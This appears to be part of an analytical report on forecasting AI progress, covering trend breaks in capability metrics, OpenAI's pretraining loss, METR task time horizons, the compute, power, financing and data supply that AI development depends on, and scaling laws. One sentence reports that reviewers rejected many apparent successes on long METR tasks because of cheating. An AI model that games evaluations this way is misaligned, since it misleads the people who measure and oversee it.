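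The researchers fitted each curve to the early data only, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Their main score was the average size of the errors up to six months ahead. They also prepared the data in four different ways, partly to stop a burst of new releases from looking like faster progress, and the main conclusions held each time.

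Progress had accelerated on the first three metrics. The pair of straight lines predicted best across them, showing a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast as for other models. The jump raises every later score by the same amount, whereas the faster growth raises them by more each year, so a forecaster who mistakes part of the jump for growth will predict too much progress.

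Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and AI companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

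If the result is real, the acceleration was probably narrower than the other three metrics suggest. Those metrics mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. They also cover many of the same models, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. These curves give similar forecasts for the next six months but diverge quickly after that. Two straight lines imply steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies unlimited capability by a fixed date. The test therefore supports extrapolating the recent rate about six months ahead, but it doesn't show which curve to use for a forecast of 2030.

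A trend at the frontier can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the ECI's 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI-assisted research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a company can catch up with a known method only once, while the feedback from AI-assisted research could continue.

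### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company measures loss as log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. A model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

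GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the standard for this measure, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

Within days, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, where the two lines meet, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

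The sevenfold figure depends on a slow period before the break, and the slope for that period averages one large drop and a long plateau. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nearly as much as the fitted line falls over the whole four years. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning.

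OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) similarly wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. gw argued that analysts should rule out this ordinary explanation before looking for others.

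If gw is right, the recent rate should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The average over the whole record gives a rough guess at the underlying pace. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four and a half years, or 0.05 a year. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The time needed to get from 0.76 to 0.70 differs greatly across the three rates.

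| Assumption | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| The rate since February 2026 continues | 0.156 | 5 months |
| Progress returns to the average since GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 14 months |
| Progress returns to the rate before the break | 0.022 | 2.7 years |

The data after the break cover less than a year, which is too short to show which of these is right. The break is large enough to detect quickly, but its size is weak evidence of how long the new rate will last.

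OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reported a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even when the model predicts the same text equally well. A change in 2024 couldn't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress and so made the acceleration look larger than a sevenfold increase in the true rate would justify. Measuring loss per byte of text would remove the problem.

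The held-out sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is the result of how it was measured. Zvi thinks this is unlikely but possible. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Developers can therefore compare models directly under shared conditions, but testing a second model on the same sample can't show whether the sample is representative. Testing on a second sample of text would be a better check.

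### Why loss and capability scores disagree

Loss measures only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss also does not capture the benefit of reasoning at length before answering. The loss curve therefore barely reflected the change that produced the 2024 break in the ECI and the task time horizon.

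The absence of a break in 2026 is harder to explain. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)*, a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's public index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, the task time horizon at 80% success doubles every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, compared with a sevenfold change in loss. But OpenAI's figure includes six months from before the loss break, so it would understate a recent acceleration.

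METR researchers have proposed that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis for why loss broke its trend while the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, did not. If the hypothesis is right, a better base model would improve less on tests that allow long reasoning than expected from its loss.

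Text also contains some randomness that no model can predict, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. OpenAI expects improvements in loss to become smaller near the floor while each one brings a larger gain in ability. If so, a forecaster who sees the loss curve flatten could wrongly predict a slowdown in capability. Forecasting capability from loss requires a stable relationship between them, which the record so far doesn't show.

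### Ceilings and errors in the task time horizon

METR's measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Strong models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which leaves few tasks that can set an upper limit on the estimate. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month of work is ten times longer, so METR could not have used those tasks to determine whether a model had reached that length.

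Cheating is also more of a problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The statistical method also affects the estimates. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting.

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans affect AI time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

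At 129 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by about five months, however far away the date is. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more the further away it is. The reanalysis is therefore good news for anyone extrapolating the trend, unless METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make those tasks look too short, and the growth rate itself could be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

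*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results as continued exponential growth on some capabilities, with weaker performance on tasks that require judgement. Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but they are expensive to time because people have to spend days or weeks on them.

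### Benchmark tasks and real work

An accurate forecast of AI performance on METR's tasks may not hold for the jobs people want AI to do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its human sample is small and biased. A computer can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's *Notes* describes one such check, in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

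If these differences always reduced the task time horizon by the same factor, the trend would still give the right growth rate, and performance on real work would trail benchmark performance by a fixed delay. Witkin's objections to the level would then matter much less for forecasting. Only data from real work can show whether the factor is constant.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimate for OpenAI is about nine hours, against 16 minutes in the internal data, a 33-fold gap. For Google, it is about six hours against nine minutes, a 41-fold gap.

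Part of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. Its human testers know little about a task beforehand, much like a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the code and the project can work up to ten times faster, according to the estimate Naam cites. If the companies' figures measure how long experienced staff take, their 16 minutes could correspond to as much as two hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale, and Google's nine minutes to as much as an hour and a half.

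Even this largest correction leaves a 3.3-fold gap at OpenAI and a 4.1-fold gap at Google. On a logarithmic scale, the correction explains about two thirds of the OpenAI gap and slightly less of Google's. The rest could come from messier tasks and stricter standards. The remaining gap is about two doublings, so at METR's recent rate, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by seven to nine months. If both grow at the same pace, that delay is short enough for the benchmark to remain a useful guide.

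Naam reports that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with 80% success, as measured inside OpenAI, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* records rapid improvement on longer tasks. From March to October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

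Both can be true. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, its steepness and its 50% point, so each month's two success rates are just enough to fit a curve. The following estimates place every task in a group at the geometric midpoint of that group's range.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

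The agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, so the curve of success rate against task length flattened. Their progress was only a little slower than METR's recent trend at the 50% success threshold, but several times slower at 80%. On METR's own tasks, time horizons at the two thresholds have grown at similar rates, so a forecaster looking only at that benchmark would expect the choice of threshold to make little difference to the growth rate.

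The choice greatly affects a long forecast. At these rates, OpenAI's agents would complete half of eight-hour tasks by mid-2027 but wouldn't reach 80% until 2034. Neither date deserves much confidence, because each curve uses only two success rates, the 80% figures lie far outside the range of those tasks, and the record covers only seven months. The calculation does show that growth can be slow at 80% while it is fast at 50%, and that someone forecasting the automation of work needs to decide how often an AI may fail.

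Changes in how researchers use the agents could distort both rates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks its staff choose to delegate. The success rate can rise if researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, or fall if they come to trust the agents and hand over harder or vaguer work. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are less realistic. A company could come closer to a test that is both consistent and realistic by setting aside a fixed sample of its real tasks and repeating them with each new model.

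Success also varies by type of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of assignments to launch a run and 25% of assignments to write code for running models. The overall success rate can therefore rise without the agents improving, if staff assign more monitoring.

### Tasks without a trend

Epoch AI has argued that extrapolation suits tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but not tasks it can't yet do. A forecaster can estimate a direction and a rough speed from a success rate that has risen from 5% to 15%, but not from one that has stayed at zero. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with any true success rate from zero to about 14%, so the model could be close to succeeding or far from it.

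In one of its newer tests, METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers would find useful, and the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so a forecast of full automation has to include a date for it, but the growth of the task time horizon on programming tasks doesn't provide one. A forecaster could split the work into smaller steps, some of which models already complete, and measure those, but this would leave out the judgement needed to choose the steps and combine the results.

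Loss can be measured for every model, however weak, so forecasters always have a trend to extend, but it doesn't show which abilities will appear. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance that mathematical breakthroughs would arrive at a loss of about 0.76, and that he doesn't know what will arrive at 0.70.

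## Supply studies: computing hardware, money, power and training data

The inputs to training are easier to forecast than the resulting capabilities, because analysts can count chips, power connections and construction sites. A supply study lists the inputs that a large training run needs, estimates how fast each can grow, and works out the largest run each would allow by a given date. The input with the lowest limit "binds", meaning it stops the trend first. The study produces a conditional forecast of one driver, the amount of compute developers could use if they were willing to pay for it. Forecasting capability from that amount requires another model.

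### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In 2024 training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether power, chips, data or latency would end that growth before 2030. Latency is a constraint because some training steps must happen one after another, which limits how much training fits into a few months, however many chips a developer has. At fourfold growth a year, a training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model of 2024.

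Epoch AI's power estimate, for example, starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement 24-fold, so a run 5,000 times as large would need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

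Epoch AI projected 90 GW of US data-centre capacity in 2030 and subtracted 60 GW for non-AI computing. It assumed that the largest AI company would get a third of the remaining 30 GW and could devote 80% of its share to one training run. That leaves 8 GW, a little more than the run needs.

The table shows the range for each constraint. The last column converts its width into years of fourfold growth.

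| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| Power, across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 3.3 years |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2.8 years |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 5.9 years |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 2.5 years |

Epoch AI concluded that the training run would probably be possible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. But even with a detailed count of inputs, the date when each limit would be reached remained uncertain by years.

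The power ceiling has since proved too low. The study's figures imply that AI data centres in North America would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic alone will each have 5 to 6 GW by then, though some of that capacity may be outside North America. The ceiling was based on suppliers' published plans, which can grow when customers offer more money. Epoch AI had called its estimates conservative and said that companies willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power.

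### Compute growth since then

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 2024 projection for 2030, 2 × 10²⁹ operations, is 400 times larger. Reaching it would take 3.7 years at the fivefold annual growth seen since 2020, or 4.3 years at fourfold growth, so the projection is still on course. But companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025, and analysts now know more about how many chips exist than about how developers use them.

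By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed as all the chips sold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

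The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. This can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI gave the example of two companies that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, their share would reach that level in three years, around the end of 2028.

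After that, the leading companies could grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to dramatically speed up economic growth.

### How far ahead compute is visible

The time needed to build things limits growth, but it also lets forecasters see what is coming. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, estimated how long a company must wait for additional compute at different scales. ("Lead time" there means the wait for construction or delivery, and "construction time" avoids confusion with the lead time of a forecast.)

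| What the company needs | Compute investment | Construction or delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

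Epoch AI reasoned that investors would wait to see the returns on one expansion before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in compute would add about a year to that wait, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. So far the slowdown hasn't come, and investors have evidently paid for the next expansion before knowing the returns on the last. OpenAI's compute spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year, but its president later testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was still tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling.

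Construction times have been more useful for predicting individual sites. Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company announcements to find in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Extending that trend gives about 3.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of September 2027. But based on the sites under construction, Epoch AI expected none to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.1 million, until the second half of 2027. The trend would therefore give about 3.5 times the expected record just before Google's Goodnight site is due to open with 2 million. Two larger sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, should bring the record back to within about 30% of the trend by January 2028.

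For record-setting sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3, and its opening dates within three months, 80% of the time. It warns that estimates for future sites are less certain and that these sites are more likely to open late than early. Even so, if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a compute forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 is off by only about four months.

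The list probably covers the largest sites until about April 2028. Companies now build such sites in two years or less, so some that will open in late 2028 are not yet under construction. Developers also need time to use a new site, and the 2024 study assumed that training runs last two to nine months. As of December 2026, forecasters can therefore estimate the compute behind new models fairly well for about two years, until around the end of 2028. Factory plans extend further, but they give only an upper limit on chip production.

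Forecasts of spending also do well over a few months. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would have capital spending of $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Financial analysts did much worse over a year. Their consensus for the five companies' 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* lists $416 billion for 2025 and now $777 billion for 2026. Applying the recent growth rate of 70% to the 2025 figure gives $707 billion for 2026, which is much closer than the analysts' January consensus.

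Vanguard's consensus figures show spending leveling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, which would be a sharp break from years of rapid growth. Analysts whose forecasts for the coming year were off by a third or more probably don't know when spending will level off.

Forecasters who know the total still don't know how much of it goes into training. Epoch AI has estimated that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's power, but companies can change that split faster than they can add capacity. Transformer attributes the pause in scaling up pretraining in 2024 and 2025 partly to limited capacity and partly to reasoning training, which brought similar gains for much less compute. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the number of chips could still have overestimated the size of pretraining runs.

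### Power

A company can build a data centre faster than a large power station, so decisions about power are the earliest sign of how much compute can run in 2030. The 2024 study estimated that new gas or solar plants take three to five years from the decision to expand. Signed power contracts and approved grid connections would let forecasters estimate compute further ahead, while disputes over who may use existing plants would reduce how far ahead they can estimate it. In one such dispute, two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and wanted to cap the supply at 300 megawatts.

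Extrapolating demand for power is less reliable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. It projected that the leading system would need 9 GW in June 2030 if trends continued, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By September 2026, the record for power at a single site was doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, the record would rise from 1.1 GW in the spring of 2026 to 9 GW in the autumn of 2028, nearly two years earlier than projected.

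That would also be close to the limit of about 10 GW that the 2024 study gave for a single site or local grid. Companies could keep scaling up by training one model across several distant sites. Google has probably done this on a smaller scale, and the study projected that the data links would cost little compared with power. If the practice becomes routine, the single-site record will be a less useful guide to the largest possible training run, and forecasters will have to rely on each company's total capacity.

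### Borrowed money

Until 2026 the hyperscalers paid for most of their construction with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the five companies' capital spending was $556.9 billion and their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $14 billion.

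The projection was less accurate for individual companies. It showed Alphabet's free cash flow reaching zero around the first quarter of 2027 and Meta's around the third. Alphabet's was already negative in the third quarter of 2026, and *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that Meta's was negative too. As in Farmer and Lafond's data, errors partly cancel when a forecaster adds up many noisy quantities.

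The deficits are likely to continue. Consensus forecasts collected by S&P Global show capital spending using up all of the group's operating cash flow in fiscal years 2026 to 2028, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. Growth in compute therefore depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds within weeks. In October 2026 the Nasdaq 100 index was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value in a month as investors questioned the returns on AI, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

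Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. It cites nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this for Google's TPU chips. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that amount if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres, with similar support from Google. This evidence comes from a period when Anthropic's revenue was rising extremely fast, so it doesn't show what lenders would do after a bad year.

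The structure of these deals also affects how soon a loss of confidence would reduce compute. Investors provided the construction money before building began, but they release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with about $24 billion due by the summer of 2027. Per gigawatt, the chips cost about three times as much as the buildings. If credit became unavailable in early 2027, the builders would probably finish most sites with committed funding, and missing chips and cancelled sites would reduce compute most in 2028 and 2029.

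Commitments that run for several years make compute easier to forecast, but they also raise the potential losses. The ratings firm Moody's counts $1.2 trillion in lease commitments by six large builders of data centres, more than $820 billion of it for leases that haven't started, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Moodys says unprecedented AI spending threatens credit quality of Amazon, Meta, Alphabet* (2026). Moody's also says the builders depend on the same few AI companies as customers and have invested in some of them. Disappointing revenue at one or two of those companies could therefore affect many sites at once, and forecast errors for individual sites, which are normally independent and cancel out, would all go in the same direction.

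### Chip supply and export controls

A break in chip supply would reduce the compute available for AI much sooner than a shortage of money would. Chips are usually in use within about three months of sale. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of the compute at the end of that year is less than a year old. A complete halt to deliveries would leave the world with 40% of the expected compute after 12 months. Such a halt is unlikely, but TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could cause one.

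Smaller shortages are more common. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip, and high-bandwidth memory limited chip output in 2025. The factories that made the processors were not the bottleneck, so a forecaster who watched only those factories would have missed the shortage. Supply can also rise abruptly. Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, because it shipped about 65% more chips and the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful. Published orders for memory, packaging and chipmaking equipment, which takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, would let forecasters see such changes earlier.

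Export controls make forecasts for China less certain than those for the United States. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Huawei's chips don't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Construction is otherwise visible two years ahead, but a government can tighten or relax export rules in a day, and China's compute could then change well within those two years. Stable rules, whether strict or loose, would allow forecasts of Chinese AI to be trusted further ahead.

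### What a compute slowdown would do to capability

To turn a compute forecast into a capability forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model with two equations. In the first, the task time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

The second describes how algorithms improve when researchers spend compute *E* on experiments:

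d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. That ratio stays constant only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, so algorithms end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, then

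growth rate of *Y* = ε · (1 + λ/β) · *g*

where ε is the percentage gain in the task time horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues argued that ε must have been constant, because both compute and the task time horizon had grown at steady rates since 2019. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the task time horizon. A slowdown in compute hits twice, once through smaller training runs and once through fewer experiments.

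A model with a four-hour task time horizon would need log₂(167/4), or 5.4, doublings to reach a 167-hour working month. At seven months per doubling, close to the long-run rate, that takes 38 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to 75 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The model then projects a one-month task time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the projected date is seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for the 80% milestone because it is more distant, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown begins.

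The researchers tested the constant ε on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in task time horizon within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had used their compute. The line flattened slightly at the top. If returns do diminish in this way, the delay in reaching a one-week task time horizon grows from two years to seven. The researchers didn't consider the test decisive because it covered only two families.

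The model's most important assumption is that experimental compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, AI systems that do research can't speed up progress without more chips, which rules out strong research feedback. Adding human staff to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still reduces growth in the task time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But in that version OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and the number of AI systems doing research could grow far faster. The projected delays depend on feedback being weak, and METR's estimate that Anthropic sped up without faster compute growth is evidence against this.

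The task time horizon now grows faster than the steady rate that Whitfill and colleagues used in the model. METR's estimate of its doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days. At that pace, the same 5.4 doublings would take 23 months, or 46 if compute growth halves. Even with that severe slowdown, the month-long milestone would arrive only eight months later than it would at the old rate with no slowdown.

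The table applies the proportional rule to several possible paths. It assumes a doubling time of 129 days when a company's compute grows fourfold a year. The rows for level spending also assume that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, that none wear out, and that the company's share of the world's chips stays the same.

| Path | Compute growth per year | Doubling time of task time horizon |
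|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025 continues | 4-fold | 4.2 months |
| OpenAI reaches 12 GW by the end of 2027 | 3.3-fold | 4.9 months |
| Leading companies grow only as fast as chip sales | 2.5-fold | 6.4 months |
| First year after spending levels off | 1.8-fold | 10 months |
| Spending stays level for many years | 1.3-fold | 22 months |

OpenAI's plans imply only a small slowdown through 2027, well within the uncertainty about the present rate. Growth could slow much more around 2028 or 2029, when the leading companies could run out of chips to take from others and spending could level off. Those years are just beyond the period covered by the sites that forecasters can now see. The evidence on compute is therefore a good reason to expect no hardware-driven break in the trend over the next two years, but it gives little support for assuming that the present rate will last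 until 2032.

### Training data

Human text seemed the easiest input to count. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock was about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to be training on that much text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, with 2028 as the central estimate.

Such a date can be estimated from the growth in training data. Under the standard scaling rule, developers increase data with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute multiplies the data they need by about 2.2 a year. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 in 2024. At that growth rate, a training run would need 20 times as much, or 300 trillion tokens, after 3.7 years, in early 2028. Each doubling of the usable stock postpones the limit by only about ten months. According to the 2024 study, images,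 video and audio could triple the available data, which would add 16 months.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, combines the limits on training data and money. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029, just as natural text runs out. It adds that if reasoning training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, matching the past six years' progress could take another 20 to 25 years.

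Developers have since found other sources of data. For example, they have a model attempt many problems with checkable answers, then train the next model on the correct solutions. These solutions include the reasoning steps, which ordinary web pages often leave out. Reinforcement learning needs environments, such as sets of programming tasks with automatic tests, instead of text. Better data also lets models learn more from each token, and Epoch AI credits it with much of the recent gain in training efficiency. OpenAI's pretraining loss on its own code has fallen faster since February 2026, so a shortage of text has not yet slowed progress on that measure.

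These methods make an early halt less likely, but they also make it harder to predict when progress will reach the limit. Forecasters could estimate how much human text exists, but they have no comparable figure for how many useful environments developers can build, or for how well practice on checkable tasks carries over to work that no computer can grade. Published measurements of how capability grows with the number and variety of environments would extend the period over which forecasts can be trusted. That period would shorten if developers came to depend on synthetic data whose benefits they had measured only at small scale, because the first sign of diminishing returns could then be a disappointing model that had already taken months to train.

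## Scaling experiments: algorithms and returns to scale

Forecasters who know how much compute developers will have in 2028 still need to know how much better it will make their models. Researchers estimate this with scaling experiments. They train a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to models that nobody has trained yet. The simplest such curve, known as a scaling law, is

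*L*(*C*) = *E* + *aC*^(−α)

*L* is the pretraining loss, *C* is the training compute, and *E* is the floor that loss would approach with unlimited compute. The constant *a* sets how far above that floor the curve starts. The exponent α is the return to scale, which determines how fast the loss above *E* shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.155, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above *E*.

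### Fitting the curve and extending it

Subtracting *E* and taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line:

log(*L* − *E*) = log *a* − α log *C*

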